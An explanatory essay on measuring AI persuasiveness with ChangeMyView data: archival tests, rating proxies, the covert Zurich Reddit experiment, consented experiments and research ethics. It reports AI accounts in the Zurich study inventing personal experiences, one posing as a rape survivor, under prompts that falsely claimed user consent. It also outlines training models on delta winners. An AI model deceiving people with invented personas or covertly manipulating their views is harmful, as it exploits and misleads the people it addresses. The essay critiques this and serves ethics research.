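Researchers could also pay people to answer recent posts under supervision, without access to AI. This would deal with both problems and let them give the human writers the same instructions, time and word limit as the model. It would cost much more than downloading an archive, and none of the new human replies would have a delta.

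## Why no live person is persuaded and what follows

In an archival test, the original poster never sees the AI's reply, so nobody knows whether it would have won a delta.

### The missing outcome

For a given thread, let *Y*(human) be 1 if the original poster gave the human reply a delta and 0 if not. Let *Y*(AI) be 1 if the same person would have given the AI reply a delta, had they read it at the time. Researchers want to know the average of

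*Y*(AI) − *Y*(human)

but the archive contains *Y*(human) for every thread and *Y*(AI) for none.

No original poster read an AI reply, so an archival test has no second group to compare with the posters who read human replies. A randomized medical trial does have two groups. Each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so one of the two possible outcomes is always missing, but because chance decides who takes it, the groups are alike on average and each can be used to estimate the other's missing outcomes.

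Collecting more threads doesn't narrow the range of possible differences between the AI and human delta rates. Suppose 3% of the human replies won deltas. Without further assumptions, the original posters might have given deltas to none of the AI replies or to all of them, so the AI rate could be anywhere from 3 percentage points below the human rate to 97 points above it. With a million threads, researchers would know the 3% almost exactly, but the range would still be 100 points wide.

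Researchers could try to find the original posters and show them the AI replies now, but the posters have already read the thread, and their opinions may have since changed for other reasons. Contacting them would also turn the archival test into a live experiment, which needs their consent.

Instead, researchers use ratings and assume that these mean the same thing for both kinds of reply. Suppose human replies that raters grade 4 or 5 win deltas 6% of the time and the rest win 2% of the time. If a quarter of the human replies get a high grade, 3% win deltas overall. If 80% of the AI replies get a high grade, the prediction for the AI is

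0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%

The 5.2% figure is a sensible guess, but the 6% and the 2% behind it come from human replies. If raters give an AI reply a 5 for fluent prose that wouldn't have impressed the original poster, the true figure could be 3% or lower. It could also be higher than 5.2% if the AI's best replies are better than human replies with the same grade.

The raters are live people, but nobody has shown that they held the original poster's view or gave it up. Dönmez and Falenska nevertheless draw conclusions in their abstract about "LLMs' persuasive power". Some raters may have changed their minds while reading, but the study didn't compare their opinions before and after.

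### How well ratings predict a change of attitude

Health campaigners have a similar problem when they choose between draft advertisements. They often ask people how effective each draft seems and hope the highest-rated one will also change the most minds. The evidence that this works is mixed.

A 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for random measurement error. This moderate correlation means that one measure accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. But *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* (Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues, 2023) also cites a review by O'Keefe, which found that perceived and actual effectiveness matched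 only 58% of the time, a rate not significantly different from chance.

Both findings can be true, because a correlation among people doesn't show which message works better. Suppose six people who favor a shoes-off rule each read one reply and rate it from 1 to 5. Researchers then measure how many points each person's agreement with the rule drops on a 100-point scale.

| Reply | Ratings from three readers | Fall in their agreement | Average rating | Average fall |
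|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot pain | 5, 4, 3 | 12, 7, 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Cold floors | 4, 3, 2 | 14, 9, 4 | 3 | 9 |

Across the six readers, those who give higher ratings usually show larger changes in agreement (a correlation of 0.70). But the reply about foot pain gets better ratings even though the reply about cold floors changes people's views more, so a researcher who relied on the ratings would choose the less persuasive reply.

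The 58% is more relevant to an archival test than the 0.41 because an archival test compares replies. But it may be too low, since a campaign's drafts probably differ less from each other than an AI reply differs from a careless human one, and raters should find large differences easier to judge.

The wording of the question may also matter. Jongenelis and colleagues showed 3,001 Australian drinkers one of three messages, such as advice to keep count of their drinks, and followed up 1,749 of them three weeks later. The drinkers had rated both the message's effect on them ("makes me stop and think about my drinking") and the message itself, such as whether it was easy to understand. Both ratings predicted whether people later reported following the advice, but ratings of the effect predicted it better (standardized coefficients of 0.17 and 0.07). With both in one model, ratings of the message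 itself were no longer a significant predictor.

This is again a correlation among people. It gives some reason to ask raters "Does this make you reconsider?" rather than "Is this persuasive?", but it doesn't prove that asking the first question would identify the best message. The first question also makes sense only if the rater shares the original poster's view, and a typical rater may not.

Using language models in place of people doesn't easily solve the problem. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which Durmus and colleagues found that models' persuasiveness scores correlated poorly with measured changes in people's attitudes. They also describe one in which Doudkin and colleagues used simulated users to predict that personalized chatbots would make people behave in more environmentally friendly ways, but real participants who used them did not differ significantly from those who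 used a chatbot without personalization. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* likewise warns against treating models' judgments as faithful proxies for changes in human belief.

### Live deltas from the Zurich experiment

The University of Zurich's covert experiment did collect the outcome missing from archived threads, because original posters read the AI comments and could award them deltas. The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, summarized the results in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an abstract that no journal has reviewed, and later decided not to publish the study.

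The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments used only the post. Personalized comments also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas.

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
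|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, trained on delta winners | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human root replies | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's percentiles, even though both are percentages. If one picks a generic AI comment and a human root reply at random, only the AI's has a delta about 16% of the time, and only the human's has one about 2% of the time. In the other four-fifths of pairs the two are level, nearly always because neither won. With half credit for ties, the AI's percentile is

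100 × [½ + ½(0.168 − 0.027)] ≈ 57

A persuader who wins six times as many deltas therefore scores only 57% on this scale, but would score 88% if researchers dropped the ties. So a persuader with a modest percentile based on deltas can still have a large advantage.

The result most relevant to the archive is that the third kind of comment, written by a model trained on delta winners, won about half as many deltas as the generic comments. This suggests that copying delta winners is not a good way to persuade people, which fits the earlier point that features of successful human replies needn't make an AI reply succeed.

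The evidence is fairly thin, however. If the researchers divided the posts evenly, each condition had about 160, and the 95% interval for the difference between 16.8% and 9.0% runs from roughly 0.5 to 15 percentage points. The generic comments also came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the third kind came from GPT-4o alone. The other models might explain part of the gap.

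#### Why the comparison with humans is uncertain

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because the rest had since disappeared. If all the conditions lost posts at the same rate and none of the missing posts had produced a delta, the generic rate would fall from 16.8% to about 7.6%. That is still nearly three times the human figure, so the deletions probably don't explain all of the lead, though they could explain a good part of it.

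The researchers randomly assigned the type of AI comment each post received, but they didn't randomize whether a human or an AI replied. Human members chose which threads to reply to and when. The AI accounts replied only to posts that didn't require knowledge of events after December 2023, usually within about 15 minutes and always within three hours. The researchers report that the AI's lead remained when they controlled for timing, but they don't report a comparison with human replies of similar length or effort.

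The system also wrote 16 candidates for each comment, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. If the candidates' quality follows a normal distribution, a perfect judge would pick one about 1.8 standard deviations better than average. If the judge's ratings correlated at only 0.2 with the original poster's, the gain would be about 0.35 standard deviations. Even so, the result is for a system that drafts and selects, whereas Dönmez and Falenska used the first answer.

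The AI accounts may have had another advantage over the models in archival tests, because they probably answered some posters more than once. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* refers to more than 1,700 AI comments, well above the number of posts.

Some comments also described invented personal experiences. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes one about a Hispanic wife and her parents' emigration from El Salvador. The researchers' planned prompts allowed the models to invent a persona. Willison points out that debaters, human or machine, who can make up personal stories might beat those who stick to the truth. Human members of the forum can lie too, but presumably most of them aren't instructed to.

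Invented experiences matter in archival tests too, because a rater who reads "I work at a shelter" under an old post can't tell whether the writer does. Researchers who want to compare arguments should tell the model not to invent experiences and check that it hasn't.

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, suggest that the bots may have been persuading other bots. They offer no evidence that many of the original posters were bots, so this seems a smaller worry than the deletions or the missing randomization. The experiment gives some reason to think that AI comments could win deltas from real posters at a higher rate than the average human reply, but it doesn't reliably show how much higher.

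### Whether anyone should use the results

The forum's moderators asked the university to prevent publication. In their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they argue that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to experiment on communities without permission. They also doubt that the findings are sound, because the researchers used several models for different parts of the work.

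The university's ethics commission answered that it had no legal power to stop publication. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but considered the risks minimal and the insights too important to suppress. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, disagreed about the risks and called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" in a post that Retraction Watch quotes.

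The argument about incentives is strongest against a journal article, which would give the researchers credit for breaking the rules. It is weaker against people who mention the figures critically, particularly because the researchers are anonymous. Ignoring the results wouldn't undo the deception, and someone deciding how to protect a forum from AI persuasion might reasonably want to know them.

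But people who use its figures still give the study some of the influence the moderators wanted to deny it. The study is also hard to check, because it hasn't been peer reviewed and its authors have withdrawn from the discussion. Anyone who cites the 17% should therefore explain where it came from, and shouldn't base a policy on it when a better experiment is available.

### What an experiment with consent adds

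Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which compared AI with expert human persuaders, show that researchers can measure whether real people are persuaded without using secret accounts on a forum. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), another version of the same work, describes the method. In the first study, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to an AI or a human persuader, talked with it or them by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again.

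Other participants had a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o on a topic unrelated to politics. People's ratings can shift a little just because they answer the same question twice, so the researchers used this group to measure that shift and counted only changes beyond it.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
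| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

A percentile would have shown that the AI ranked first, but not that the debaters had almost two-thirds of its effect. The ratings also show that, among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 points among those with fairly high agreement, perhaps because the second group had less room to increase their agreement. An archival test whose raters don't hold the view in question can't detect such a difference.

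Researchers can also measure what participants do afterward, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with donations, and they can contact participants again later. Noels and colleagues report that few studies of AI persuasion have followed up with participants. Costello and colleagues did so with conspiracy believers about 10 days and two months after a conversation with GPT-4, and found that the reduction in belief had persisted.

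Participants in the experiment knew they were in a study and, unlike ChangeMyView posters, hadn't posted an opinion and asked strangers to argue against it. The debaters also chose proposals they expected to argue well. We therefore can't tell from the results how many deltas the same AI would win on ChangeMyView.

Researchers could combine the two approaches and use archived posts with live readers:

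1. Ask volunteers how strongly they agree with the claim in an old post, on a scale from 0 to 100, and keep those who agree.

2. Show each of them the post with a randomly chosen text. This could be a human reply that won a delta, a human reply that didn't, an AI reply or something unrelated.

3. Ask for their agreement again, immediately and a month later.

The two kinds of human reply would also show whether deltas predict attitude change in people other than the original poster. The main cost is the number of participants. If *σ* is the standard deviation of people's changes and *δ* is the difference the researchers want to detect, each group needs about

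*n* = 15.7 × *σ*² / *δ*²

people for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. With *σ* at 20 points and *δ* at 3, that is roughly 700 people per group.

The volunteers would still not be the original posters, and they might hold the same view for different reasons. For example, a post might argue that guests should take off their shoes because of dirt, while a volunteer agrees because of noise. Even an excellent reply about dirt may then not persuade the volunteer. Researchers could ask volunteers to write their own reasons, but the archived human replies would no longer address those reasons.

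### The moderators' case for archival work

The moderators had good reason to present OpenAI's use of a downloaded copy as the better method. An archival test doesn't deceive anyone on the forum or expose people who came to talk about sexual violence to an AI that claims to be a rape survivor, as one of the Zurich accounts did. Alpert and Adams make the same comparison and note that OpenAI recruited testers.

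The Zurich researchers answer this in their abstract, where they write that existing studies take place in artificial settings and often rely on paid participants who know they are being observed, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to ordinary life. This is a fair description of archival tests, and it weakens the moderators' claim that the experiment showed "nothing new", since the Zurich comments got reactions from people who held the views being challenged.

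But the limits of archival tests don't justify a covert experiment. The researchers told the moderators that disclosing that the comments used AI would have made the study unfeasible. They could still have asked the moderators first, or recruited people willing to discuss their views with a partner who might be an AI. The moderators have allowed a live experiment before, when Manzoor and colleagues hid members' delta totals. They say they would have refused this one, and that was the community's decision to make, even if it inconvenienced the researchers.

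Moderators can say whether an experiment fits the forum's rules, but they can't consent to it on behalf of every member. Researchers who have the moderators' approval for a live study should therefore also ask the posters for consent.

### What researchers owe the authors of archived posts

An archival test can't change the views of the people in the archive, which removes the worst problem with the Zurich experiment. Those people wrote for strangers on a public website, but that doesn't mean they agreed to the test. Someone who posted about an abusive parent in 2014 expected replies from other members, and could hardly have expected a company to use the post to measure a machine's persuasiveness.

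Alpert and Adams report that the Zurich prompts included the false statement that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". This statement would also be false in a prompt for an archival test.

Research-ethics rules often require little of people who study public posts. In the United States, for example, the federal rules apply mainly when researchers interact with people or use identifiable private information, and they often don't cover a company that funds its own tests. But researchers do interact with the raters, so they should tell them that some replies may come from an AI, and tell them afterward if a reply contained invented evidence.

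Researchers can reduce the risks to posters even where no rule requires it. They can paraphrase sensitive posts in their papers, because searching for an exact quotation can reveal the poster's username. They can also avoid inferring personal traits. The Zurich system inferred posters' ethnicity and politics from up to 100 of their past posts and comments, and someone with an archive could do the same without contacting anyone.

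The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who ask first. Asking gives the community a chance to object, and moderators may know which threads are too sensitive to use. It doesn't amount to permission from each author, which would be nearly impossible to get for thousands of pseudonymous accounts from a decade ago.

#### Deletion requests

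Deleting a post today doesn't delete the copies researchers downloaded in 2015. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, but has exceptions that can cover research. A poster may also not know which laboratories hold a copy.

Researchers could check each post against the live forum before a test and leave out any that its author has removed. They could also share post identifiers instead of text, so that anyone who rebuilds the collection gets only what is still public. Two laboratories that download the posts a year apart would then have slightly different sets, and deletions may not be random. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because removing a post is a clear sign that the author no longer wants it online.

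#### Reddit's agreement with OpenAI

Retraction Watch doesn't report whether OpenAI's agreement to train its models on Reddit content also covered the ChangeMyView test. Permission to train a model on posts doesn't necessarily include permission to show them to paid evaluators. The moderators' phrase "a downloaded copy" might suggest that OpenAI used an existing public copy, in which case it may not have relied on the agreement.

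Reddit has objected strongly to other uses of its forum, as the headline of 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows. But a license from Reddit shows only that the company allows a use, not that the people who wrote the posts would approve. OpenAI could therefore reasonably state where it got the text and how it treated posts that users had deleted.

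#### Training models to win deltas

The archive can also help someone build a more persuasive model, because deltas mark the arguments that worked. The Zurich researchers had a model imitate winning replies, with limited success, but that is only the simplest method. A developer could also train a scorer on both winning and losing replies, have a model write many drafts, and reward it for the ones that score highest.

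Noels and colleagues describe a similar approach in debt collection. Kong and colleagues trained a scorer on records of whether people had repaid their debts, and its scores agreed closely with experts' ratings.

Better archival tests could make it easier to train models to persuade. Researchers want a substitute judge that accurately predicts original posters' decisions, but such a judge would be equally useful for teaching a model which arguments to use. Today's judges are probably too inaccurate to help much with this training. If they improve, researchers could publish the judges' accuracy but keep the trained judges private. That would slow other developers only a little, because the Winning Arguments corpus has been public since 2016 and anyone can train a judge on it.
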